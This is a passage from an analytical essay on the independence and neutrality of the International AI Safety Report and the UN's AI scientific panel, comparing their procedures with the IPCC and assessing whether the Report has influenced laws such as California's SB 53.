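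The IPCC is stricter. In its 2021 communications strategy, quoted by Pearce and Lindemer, it expects spokespeople to present information from the approved reports and "refrain from public statements that could be interpreted as advocacy". A call for compulsory licensing would break that rule.

The rule protects the IPCC's reputation for neutrality, but it has not stopped others from turning the findings into slogans. In 2018 the *Guardian* interpreted two statements in an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming as a warning that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. Activists in Extinction Rebellion and the Sunrise Movement took up the deadline, as did the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme. Some prominent climate scientists objected that there was no "cliff edge", but the IPCC never issued an official clarification. Pearce and Lindemer think that as climate politics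 becomes more contested, staying policy-neutral may be as risky for the IPCC as giving up neutrality.

There are good reasons to tolerate a chair with strong opinions. Almost anyone who knows enough about AI to lead such a review has views on what to do about it, and readers can allow for views they know about. The contrast between the speech and the Report also counts in the Report's favour. If Bengio had used the text to promote his own programme, it would probably contain a case for licensing and omit the firm reassurances about autonomous cyberattacks, which were out of date within months.

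The chair's influence is harder to rule out in the choice of subject. He decides the scope, and the Report's focus on the emerging risks of the most advanced models covers much the same ground as his campaign. That could be because he sincerely considers these risks the most important. A minister who disagrees with that judgement will find few false statements in the Report, but may still wonder whether another chair would have kept the chapters on privacy and bias. A rule against advocacy would only hide this problem, because a chair who kept the same opinions private would still decide the scope. Letting several people who disagree decide the scope would help more.

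### Conflicts of interest

Two days after Bengio published his speech, the British newspaper *Byline Times* raised a different question about independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN's scientific panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work the panel has assessed. According to the newspaper, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. The UN panel is a separate body from the International AI Safety Report, with its own members, funding and rules. The allegation is therefore not evidence against the Report, even though Bengio is involved in both.

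Acknowledging a conflict of interest also does not mean admitting that it affected any finding. The UN requires the panel's members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Kahl reports that these declarations were assessed before the members were nominated, and that remedies were agreed where necessary, such as having a member step aside from a decision. He considers this a good example of how to handle conflicts of interest.

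Outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July that the preliminary report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but didn't give amounts or conditions, or include declarations of interest by individual members. They added that this was not evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its own confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues would prefer the UN panel to follow the medicines agency.

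Such ties could bias an assessment in either direction. The panel includes employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), and one might expect them to play down the risks of their employers' products. Bak-Coleman has the opposite suspicion about organisations that test AI models. He argues that many of them grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk, and that they share staff and board members with one another and with the industry. Such donors would presumably like to hear that the risks are grave. In his speech, Bengio mentioned the suspicion that companies' own warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that many independent experts had validated the evidence of dangerous behaviour. That is the right kind of reply, because a breach of a company's servers is real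 even if someone has a motive to exaggerate.

To avoid conflicts of interest, Bengio excluded input from representatives of private companies when preparing the interim International AI Safety Report, although Japan's nominee to the advisory panel, Hiroaki Kitano, came from Sony. Bengio then invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition because they do much of the research. Excluding them again would have made the Report look more independent but left it less well informed.

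Kahl's questions are about Bengio's own positions. In April 2025, the British government announced that it planned to pay £720,000, without a competitive tender, to Mila, which Bengio founded, to support work on the Report. The government prepared an assessment of conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but has not published it. A research programme run by the AI Security Institute also awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, another non-profit Bengio founded, for a project he leads. He sits on that programme's advisory board. A minister told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared. Kahl stresses that his questions are for the institutions and are not allegations against Bengio.

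LawZero works on making AI safe, so the Report's finding that current safeguards are insufficient strengthens the case for funding it. The institute that funds LawZero also houses part of the Report's secretariat. Nothing suggests that these links changed the text, and many researchers with no stake in LawZero have reached the same conclusion about safeguards. But a sceptical official cannot check how the overlap was handled. The British government could publish the conflict assessment, or even a summary of it, with very little effort.

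## Does the need for agreement between governments weaken the findings?

Governments can influence a scientific assessment by negotiating its wording as well as by funding it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) mentions an accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. If the same happens with the International AI Safety Report, words such as "limited" and "uncertain" may reflect what about thirty governments could accept, and the evidence may be more worrying than the text suggests.

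### How a veto weakens a text

Suppose scientists write that some harm is "very likely". One government accepts this, a second will accept nothing stronger than "likely", and a third nothing stronger than "possible". If each can block the sentence, the published version will say "possible", even if the other two governments and all the scientists think that is too weak. Adding a fourth government will weaken the sentence further if that government is more reluctant than the other three, and cannot strengthen it.

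When every government must approve each sentence, fewer sentences survive as the number of governments grows. If each government has a 1% chance of rejecting any given sentence, and they decide independently, 74% of sentences would survive with 30 governments but only 34% with 107. In practice, governments with similar interests object to the same sentences, so the percentages would be higher. If it took a third of the governments to block a sentence, nearly all sentences would survive.

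Some governments want stronger wording, though the argument assumes that they all push in the same direction. When two governments disagree about a sentence, they may cut it or add qualifications until it is long and vague. They can also trade, each accepting a sentence it dislikes in return for one it wants. A reluctant government has a great deal of power if a sentence is deleted when governments fail to agree, but little if the scientists' draft stands.

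### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), governments approve the Summary for Policymakers but only accept the full report. This means they agree, without going through its wording, that the full report gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. Apart from small editorial corrections, authors may then change the full report only to keep it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing.

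The authors also have some power over the summary, because they judge whether a proposed change fits the underlying report (Hughes, 2024, *The Politics of Approval*). A government therefore cannot simply insert a false claim, but the authors cannot always stop delegates from making a true sentence vaguer or deleting it.

No government has a formal veto. Under the IPCC's long-standing rules, delegates must do their best to reach consensus and, if they fail, explain their differing views, which are recorded on request. But a session usually lasts about five days, and a delegation that keeps objecting as time runs out can often get a passage dropped.

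This happened in Berlin in April 2014, when 107 governments met to approve a summary on cutting emissions. The draft sorted countries into four income groups and compared their emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had binding targets, and governments were negotiating its replacement. Grouping countries by income could have helped justify asking more of those that had grown richer since the protocol was agreed, so several developing countries with rising emissions opposed it.

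Saudi Arabia also raised a scientific objection, quoted by Third World Network, that comparisons between income groups can mislead because countries move between groups over time. This is a fair point, because if a large country becomes rich enough to join a higher group, that group's emissions will rise even if no country emits more than before. A note under the figures could have explained this, but delegates deleted all four figures and the accompanying paragraphs after a smaller group had failed to agree over three days.

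The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report especially summary* points out that the scientists kept the figures in the full report. The Center for American Progress adds that the summary is the most visible part, so deleting the figures from it still mattered. According to Hughes, authors know that hardly anyone except reviewers, other researchers and students reads a whole chapter. A busy minister was therefore unlikely to see the figures in the full report.

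Governments that want to weaken a finding do not always succeed. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the finding that human greenhouse gas emissions had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, but the published summary kept "very likely". Approval can also lengthen a text. The 2022 summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during its approval, and its length may trouble readers more than its blandness. During that approval, Saudi Arabia intervened seven times to add the word "unabated", which would limit a sentence about fossil fuels to those burned without capturing the carbon.

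One argument for letting governments edit is that some of what looks like political interference may correct a bias in the draft. Hughes calculates that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the IPCC's two most recent assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied about a third. For many developing countries, the approval session is the main chance to challenge how scientists from richer countries have framed the problem.

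But the sessions favour governments with large delegations. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the sessions Hughes counted, 104 usually sent a single delegate, who cannot attend two meetings at once or stay alert through several nights. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions in the latest round. The final wording is therefore what the most reluctant of the well-staffed governments will accept.

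### Who decides the wording of the Report?

The International AI Safety Report has no approval session. Under the UK government's principles of February 2024, Bengio has the final say on wording, but he and the secretariat should work towards consensus among the Expert Advisory Panel. The panel should meet at least twice for each report. A member who still objects to the near-final draft can have a differing view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

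Ireland's nominee dissented in 2024, and the interim edition included a page of his objections. Similar objections at an IPCC session might have led governments to cut text instead. This matters because recording dissent lets a reader see both the finding and who disputes it.

The 2026 edition describes the governments' role even more narrowly. Bengio and colleagues say that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and that the writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The writers also received comments from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from about 30 civil society organisations.

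A week after publication, two of the Report's writers, Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, described how this worked on a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. StationLM's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) transcribes the episode. Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, said that the writers did not have to accept feedback from governments or companies, but had to take account of some feedback from the Report's own leaders and advisers. He recalled that a prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph in the first chapter and failed to get it changed.

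This testimony is useful, but it comes from people with an interest in the Report's reputation. The example also concerns a company. Neither writer said whether any government had asked for a change or, if one had, how the writers responded.

The text also provides some evidence that reluctant governments could not veto sentences. Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with states are using AI in cyber operations, a subject some nominating governments might prefer to avoid. The report also includes a sentence against releasing open-weight models without evaluating the risks, which a government opposed to any duty on developers would surely have struck out. These sentences would have been unlikely to survive line-by-line approval, though they do not show that the writers resisted every pressure.

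### The UN panel and its "broad consensus"

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments a different kind of control. In September 2024, they agreed to create it as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, sets out the panel's mandate. Its forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they produce a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may also publish briefs on particular themes.

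The UN secretary-general recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications. The 19 women and 21 men chosen took up their posts in February 2026.

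Governments argued about how much influence to have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Everyone more or less agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel, although four of its 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm.

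Oweke was a party to this dispute, so his account may favour his own side, but it fits what is known of the drafts. A June 2025 version (United Nations, 2025) did not require "balanced geographic representation" on the panel, but the United Nations draft of mid-July did, and the phrase stayed in the final resolution. The developing countries' position also resembles their earlier concern about the IPCC. An assessment that is independent of all governments may still depend on the universities and companies of a few countries, and a government with few AI researchers may see a formal role as its only protection.

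The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution, which does not explain how the panel should make decisions. An assembly of member states sets such rules for the IPCC, but the UN panel has no such assembly above it. Its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and its co-chairs only have to update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.

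However, governments did restrict the panel to non-military AI in the resolution. They therefore don't need to weaken statements about autonomous weapons, because the panel may not make any. This restriction probably removes more from the panel's reports than any line-by-line editing would have, and it leaves no visible gap in the text.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims full discretion over the content of its first report, the *Preliminary Report* (2026). The report represents a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues complain that this smooths over the disagreement one should expect among 40 experts from different disciplines and regions. They want the panel to publish how it reaches decisions, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views.

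They have a good case. "Broad consensus" could mean that 38 members supported a sentence or that 25 did. If the panel in practice cuts any sentence that a few members dislike, its experts could weaken the findings just as governments with vetoes could. If it keeps such sentences, readers should be able to find out which ones they are. The disclaimer covers the whole report, so it does not show whether the panel cut disputed sentences or which ones it kept.

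| | IPCC summary | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | Scientists and officials elected by governments | The chair | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Can a government block a sentence? | In practice, often | No | No |
| Who has the last word | Governments, while authors check accuracy | The chair and writers | The 40 members, by an unpublished rule |
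| How readers learn of dissent | Recorded on request | Footnote or appendix | A general disclaimer |

### Pressure without a veto

The simple form of the lowest-common-denominator charge therefore does not fit the International AI Safety Report. But writers may still soften a sentence because they expect an objection, even if nobody can block the sentence.

At the Berlin session, for example, a lead author told delegates that he and his colleagues had played down some issues when they restructured one section, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). They had removed a direct reference to the climate convention's objective, which Venezuela and Bolivia wanted restored, and a paragraph on the ethics of international cooperation, including how to share the effort fairly. They made these cuts before the line-by-line discussion began, so anyone who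 studied only the changes made in the meeting room would have missed them. The cuts followed comments from experts as well as governments, so it is hard to tell who was responsible.

Bengio has reasons to anticipate objections too. He has to seek consensus among the panel's members, and he relies on them to promote the Report at home. Some are close to their governments. Canada, for instance, nominated its chief science adviser, according to the British government's notice *International AI Safety Report*. An unhappy government can also stop nominating members, though this is a weaker threat than a veto because it doesn't remove the sentence the government objects to. The 2026 edition was published without a nomination from the United States.

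Outsiders cannot easily tell how much softening there is. The IPCC publishes governments' comments on its drafts, though it removed most of the countries' names from the 2014 set. No similar collection seems to be public for the International AI Safety Report. Publishing one would show whether governments had asked for changes and how the writers responded.

Britain has more opportunities for influence than other governments. It wrote the procedures, and the 2026 edition is Crown property. On the podcast, Clare said that the secretariat in the AI Security Institute was responsible only for delivering the Report, and that the writers had contracts with Mila. But the British government had planned to pay Mila for this work, so the contracts separate the writers from British officials more than from British money. The 2024 principles also gave the secretariat more than clerical duties. It was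 to advise the chair on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text suitable for a policy audience, and to coordinate edits after the panel's comments.

Those principles covered only the first report, and the arrangements may have changed. A chair with a university job also needs this kind of help to handle thousands of comments. Still, an official who collates comments can influence which ones the writers notice. Britain could probably ask for a change to a passage in an ordinary meeting, while Kenya or Chile would have to send a comment.

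The report's more than 100 contributors may also weaken the findings by trying to agree with each other. If 100 contributors each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, 63% of sentences would draw at least one objection. The writers can overrule objections, but doing so takes time and goodwill, and adding "some experts argue" is much easier. The scientific habit of avoiding dramatic claims adds to this effect.

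One example may be the 2026 edition's verdict that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient", which it gives without stating a standard for sufficiency. A contributor who thinks the techniques are nearly good enough can accept this phrase, and so can one who thinks they are hopeless. When the podcast host asked Casper for his personal view, he was much more definite. He thought that many failures of closed models now have more to do with how companies manage risk than with the limits of the best technical safeguards. That view is more useful to an official, because it suggests checking whether companies use the safeguards that already exist.

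Casper's remark does not prove that the group diluted his findings. He was speaking for himself, and a joint review should not adopt one researcher's opinion just because it is clearer. He and Clare also said they searched the document for words such as "uncertain", "unclear" and "debate" and found 283 instances in about 150 pages. Many of these surely reflect real gaps in the evidence. To identify the others, a reader would have to compare each hedged sentence with the studies it cites. If the studies reach a firmer conclusion, something other than the evidence probably softened the sentence.

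Governments cannot edit the UN panel's next annual report, but the panel will be under pressure as it writes because it will know that they may soon decide its future. The report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. Under the 2025 resolution, the General Assembly may use a review at the session that begins that September to decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue.

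### One report or two?

Pouget and colleagues considered these problems in August 2024, before the UN panel existed. Their paper came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and a research group at Oxford University. Two of its authors, Scott Singer and Kwan Yee Ng, later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. Pouget and colleagues praised the interim edition but listed several limits. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain alone had set the procedures. The report's writers also had no way to use classified or proprietary data or to hear from the public.

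Fixing these limits would create new ones. Involving more governments makes them more willing to accept the findings, but it slows the work and gives them more chances to interfere. Covering more subjects attracts countries that care more about access to AI than about catastrophes, but it leaves less room for each risk and more to argue over. Relying on peer-reviewed research improves rigour, but it excludes much of what companies know about their newest models. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single organisation could satisfy all these demands.

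They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists together produce a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits every few years. Independent scientists would write a separate report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The UN could draw on the second report without having to accept it, and the two bodies could share advisers and experts.

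Speed is a strong argument for keeping them separate. The IPCC's process typically takes five to seven years. An ability that doubles every seven months would grow about 380-fold in five years, so an AI assessment produced at that pace would be useless as a guide to current systems. It could still be useful on questions that change more slowly, such as how countries without large data centres might share in the benefits of AI.

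The annual report would need a permanent host, and the authors rated three candidates. They used "robust" to mean able to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

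None of the three has taken over the International AI Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN against a purely scientist-led process, warning that it might dilute the attention to AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The UN nevertheless created a panel in 2025 that is led by scientists, publishes every year and has no approval step. There are now two quick, independent reports, with Bengio prominent in both, and none that governments have approved.

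In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which had co-hosted the workshop, suggested a possible compromise. An advisory council for the UN panel could amend the report's wording if two-thirds of the council's members agreed, and a dissenting member could add a footnote. Under this rule, one reluctant government could not have removed a finding. But the council would also have had to approve the final report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. A little over a third of its members could have threatened to reject the whole document unless the scientists changed a few sentences.

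A safer version would leave the full report to the scientists and ask governments to approve only a short summary. The summary would probably understate the evidence, but even reluctant governments would have accepted its points and would find it harder to deny them later. Anything they cut would still be in the full report, as the four figures were in 2014.

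## Has neutrality won governments' support, and have they acted on the Report?

The usual defence of the International AI Safety Report's neutrality is practical. Governments with opposing policies can all support a report that recommends nothing, the argument goes, and their support does more good than recommendations would. In steps:

1. Governments disagree about how to regulate AI.
2. A report that took sides would lose the support of some of them.
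3. Governments are more likely to use findings from a report they support.
4. Governments that use the findings will manage the risks of AI better.
5. Therefore the Report's neutrality serves risk management.

The premises are all claims about how governments behave, so the Report's record since 2024 offers a rough test of them.

### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Some research backs the idea that support leads to use. Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that science is more likely to affect what people do when its organisers strengthen its salience, credibility and legitimacy together. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article about how scientists communicate during volcanic crises.

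*From regional climate models to usable information* defines the three terms. Information is credible if it meets scientific standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. It is legitimate if the people who produced it worked fairly and without bias, and considered the values and concerns of everyone with a stake in it. It is salient, or relevant to its users, if it meets their needs and helps them make well-informed decisions. Information needs enough of all three, so a great deal of legitimacy cannot make up for a lack of relevance.

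The rule against recommendations mainly helps the Report's legitimacy, because a government that dislikes regulation can trust the process more if the writers cannot argue for regulation. But the rule may make the Report less relevant, because an official choosing between two laws will find no recommendation in it. Neutrality therefore helps only if governments would otherwise distrust the Report and the findings are still relevant enough without recommendations.

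### Would a report that took sides lose governments?

Governments disagree about AI regulation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. The European Union had already passed its AI Act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI safety researcher who attended, describes the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

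It is harder to show that taking sides would have driven governments away from the Report, because nobody has published a version that takes sides. The summit's closing statement is a partial test. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the leaked draft vague and free of firm commitments, so the statement should have been easy to sign, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The *Times* reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations.

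The comparison is loose because a summit statement, unlike a scientific review, commits the governments that sign it. But it does show that a government may object to a subject as well as to a recommendation. The Report's 2025 edition covered both loss of control and environmental impacts, so leaving out recommendations would not have satisfied a government that wanted neither subject mentioned.

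There is also evidence that governments will accept some advice. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, told a session at the Delhi summit that 50 countries had adopted its 2019 AI Principles, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). These principles are recommendations, but governments agreed on them among themselves, and they are general enough to leave each country free to decide what to do about them.

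The premise is therefore more plausible in a narrower form, that a report loses governments' support by recommending a specific policy that some of them oppose. For example, Britain has so far relied on voluntary testing. If the Report had recommended compulsory outside testing, the British government would have been funding a recommendation to change its own approach. Ministers might have tolerated that, but they would have had a reason to stop the funding.

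### The United States' refusal

China, the European Union and Britain backed the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had listed, did not answer a journalist who asked why. The United States may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international agreements more generally. In January 2026, the month before publication, it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

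The case does show that neutrality is not enough to keep a government's support. The rule against recommendations applied to both full editions, in slightly different words, but the United States backed only the first. The administration had changed by the second. Bengio and colleagues wrote the first while Joe Biden was president and published it on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump took office.

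Neutrality may still have helped, since a report full of recommendations might have lost the support of several more governments. Outsiders don't know the reason for the refusal, so they can't tell what it implies about neutrality.

| Possible reason for the refusal | Could a more neutral report have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| A general retreat from international agreements | No |
| Dislike of AI safety as a subject | No, unless the writers dropped the subject |
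| Disagreement with a particular finding | No, unless the finding went beyond the evidence |
| A belief that the Report favours regulation | Perhaps |

The wider retreat is probably the best guess, given the timing and what Vance said in Paris. But American officials could have found some support for the last reason in the Report's text, such as the statement that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks. If such statements put them off, the Report lost American support because it was less neutral than it was supposed to be.

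Of the 30 countries, 29 still nominated advisers, but this is a modest kind of support that takes little effort and does not commit a government to the findings. Losing the United States matters more than losing one country in thirty would suggest, because most of the leading AI developers are based there and its government has more power over them than any other. American scientists and companies still contributed to the 2026 edition, so the refusal did little harm to its credibility. It mainly made the findings less likely to reach the officials who deal with the leading developers.

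### The Report at the summits

If governments' support for the Report led them to use it, we would expect them to consider it at their own summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the interim edition appeared alongside new safety frameworks from AI companies. France hosted the next summit, renamed it the AI Action Summit, and put more emphasis on innovation and economic opportunity. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment.

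When the Paris summit opened, the first full edition of the Report was less than two weeks old, and France had an expert on the Report's advisory panel. Even so, RUSI's commentary describes the discussion of the Report as relegated to "a back room", while presentations on security threats were held in hotels around Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh wants governments to pay more attention to extreme risks, so his disappointment is unsurprising. But he also noticed that the summit included little discussion of harms that AI is already causing. The hosts seem to have wanted less talk of risk in general, and a neutral account of the risks was no more welcome than any other.

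The 2026 edition was received much better in Delhi than the previous edition had been in Paris. India's technology minister wrote a foreword to it, and on 20 February the summit held an hour-long discussion of the Report with Bengio, Singapore's digital minister and other experts. The Report was equally neutral at both summits, so neutrality cannot explain the difference, which probably reflects the hosts' priorities.

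In June 2026, about a week after the US government halted the release of models by Anthropic, the British High Commission in Ottawa held a discussion of the new edition. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that speakers and guests wanted countries such as Canada to form a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One policy adviser thought Canada was too weak to act alone, and said that if its prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Another speaker had met staff at the big American AI companies who wanted smaller countries to step in because they did not trust the US government to act in good faith.

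The rules of the event prevented BetaKit from naming these people. They made no decisions, but their conversation went straight from a report without recommendations to a proposal for a new international authority that would leave out China, which backs the Report. Neutrality may help countries agree on the evidence, but some readers will use that evidence to make plans that exclude the countries they distrust.

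### What Singapore's minister asked for

Josephine Teo, the minister who took part in the Delhi discussion, said policymakers have to turn research on AI safety into "operable guardrails", by which she meant standards, regulations and laws, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Singapore does not make aircraft, but it could not run a busy airport without taking an interest in how manufacturers build them, airlines maintain them and controllers direct them. It is in much the same position with AI models, most of which come from companies abroad.

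At a second session that day, she added that aviation regulators decide how far apart aircraft must be on a runway only after a lot of research, testing and simulation. She wanted similar work on whether AI policies are effective and what they cost.

In the runway example, a relevant finding might be that the chance of an accident is one in a million per landing at one spacing and one in ten million at a wider spacing that lets fewer aircraft land. These numbers are invented, but scientists could report such figures without recommending either spacing, and a minister could then decide whether the extra safety was worth the lost landings. The Report rarely offers anything so precise about safeguards for AI, mostly because nobody has done the measurements, and dropping neutrality would not supply them. If a report recommended a particular safety test on today's evidence, Teo would have a rule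 without the kind of research that makes runway rules trustworthy.

Singapore can act quickly when it is clear what to do. In 2025 it passed a law requiring online services to remove harmful AI-generated images after someone notifies them. Teo mentioned this law in a discussion of the Report but did not say the Report had influenced it, and the harm was obvious without a scientific review.

Whether governments can use the findings to manage risk better depends partly on whether they have the staff and money to act on them. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned at the second session that standards have no effect unless an agency exists to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank thought developing countries would need early help from richer ones to build safety into their AI systems.

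### Has the Report changed any laws?

Officials may cite a report in their documents, or they may also adopt its definitions or arguments, in which case it has influenced their wording. Saying that the report influenced a decision is a stronger claim, because it means officials would have chosen differently without it.

| Document | Cites the Report? | Influence on wording | Influence on a decision |
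|---|---|---|---|
| California working group's report, June 2025 | Yes | A definition | None shown |
| California Assembly committee's analysis of Senate Bill 53, September 2025 | Yes, often | A definition, the groups of risks and the evidence dilemma | None shown |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter, July 2025 | No | Possible, through Bengio | None shown |
| Singapore Consensus on research priorities, 2025 | Yes | Likely | None shown |
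| Australian government's web page on the 2025 edition | Yes | A summary of the findings | None shown |

#### California

The clearest evidence of use comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated the largest AI models, and asked three experts to lead work on a better approach. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), quotes the International AI Safety Report's definition of artificial general intelligence and lists Bengio among the reviewers of a draft.

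State legislators then took up a new bill, Senate Bill 53. Before a hearing on 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published an analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), which relies heavily on the Report. It takes from the Report the same definition, the description of AI agents, some forecasts of computing power and the 2025 edition's three groups of risks. It also quotes the Report at length on the evidence dilemma to explain why legislators face a hard choice over the more speculative risks.

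The analysis introduces the Report as the work of "nearly 100 internationally recognized experts from 30 countries", which is some of the best evidence for the defence of neutrality. The committee evidently expected the number of countries to impress legislators, and half as many would have impressed them less. The analysis does not mention that the Report makes no recommendations, so neutrality helped only if it kept those countries involved.

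However, the committee took the bill's contents from elsewhere. According to its analysis, the bill is meant to carry out the recommendations of the California working group. Bommasani and colleagues set out eight policy principles, which favour more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of serious incidents, but did not argue for or against any particular bill. The bill requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Legislators could have found these ideas in the working group's principles without reading the International AI Safety Report.

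The principles may have had more influence because they were more specific, or because legislators had good reason to think the governor would sign a bill that followed the working group's advice. He had vetoed the previous bill and commissioned the group himself.

Politics also shaped the later amendments more than evidence did. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Supporters of the audits could have quoted the Report's finding that existing tests often miss hazards, but any who did failed to persuade legislators to keep the requirement.

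#### The European code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does not mention the Report, though it refers to the international network of AI safety institutes and to a report on security by the research organisation RAND.

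The Report could still have influenced the code through Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical measures against systemic risk. The code requires companies to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Report's 2025 edition discusses all four, but so do many other documents. Also, a statement by the code's chairs on the Future of Life Institute's website indicates that the European Commission appointed them in autumn 2024, before the first full edition came out. The Report and the code may resemble each other simply because some of the same people read the same research.

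The two documents handle uncertainty differently. In the Report, Bengio and his co-authors describe the evidence dilemma and leave governments to resolve it. In the code, published less than six months later, Samwald and colleagues have companies recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where the science does not yet allow a full assessment. They also require a safety margin in case tests are wrong or safeguards fail. Bengio could help to write both because European legislators had already decided that developers must reduce these risks, and the code only had to set out how.

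#### Singapore and Australia

The Singapore Consensus is a list of AI safety research priorities that scientists from several countries agreed on in 2025. It builds openly on the Report, and Singapore was preparing a second edition of the Consensus in February 2026. It is a good example of scientists using the Report and may affect which safeguards exist in a few years, but it does not require companies or governments to do anything.

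The Australian government's website presents the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues, names Australia's member of the advisory panel and explains why the findings matter. The British government had asked panel members to arrange this kind of promotion. The page gives no sign that Australia changed a policy as a result.

### Why influence is hard to show

The Report may have had an effect even though no decision has been proven to result from it. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* distinguishes concrete use of research, in which a finding directly shapes a specific decision, from conceptual use, in which policymakers gradually absorb ideas. Concrete use is hard to demonstrate because many other things affect a decision. Conceptual use can be important even when nobody remembers where an idea came from.

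The phrase "evidence dilemma" may be an example of conceptual use. It has spread from the Report to California's Assembly, and the UN panel has described the same problem. An official who thinks in these terms will at least notice that waiting for proof is a choice with its own risks. The UN panel is weak evidence of conceptual use, though, because Bengio co-chairs it and may have brought the idea with him.

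To measure the Report's effect on Senate Bill 53, one would need to know what would have happened without the Report. If the Report had raised the bill's chance of becoming law from 90% to 93%, for example, the bill's passage could not reveal that effect. California's senators had passed a version of the bill by 37 votes to none, which suggests that few of them needed persuading. Many were presumably already willing to regulate the largest models in 2024, when they passed the bill that Newsom vetoed.

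Citations are a poor substitute for this missing comparison, because a committee may cite a report to justify what it has already decided, and an official who changes her mind after reading one may never mention it. A draft law that changed after a particular finding was published would be better evidence. For example, drafters might stop accepting "unlearning" as a safeguard after learning how easily people can reverse it. No such case seems to be publicly known.

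### What the IPCC has achieved

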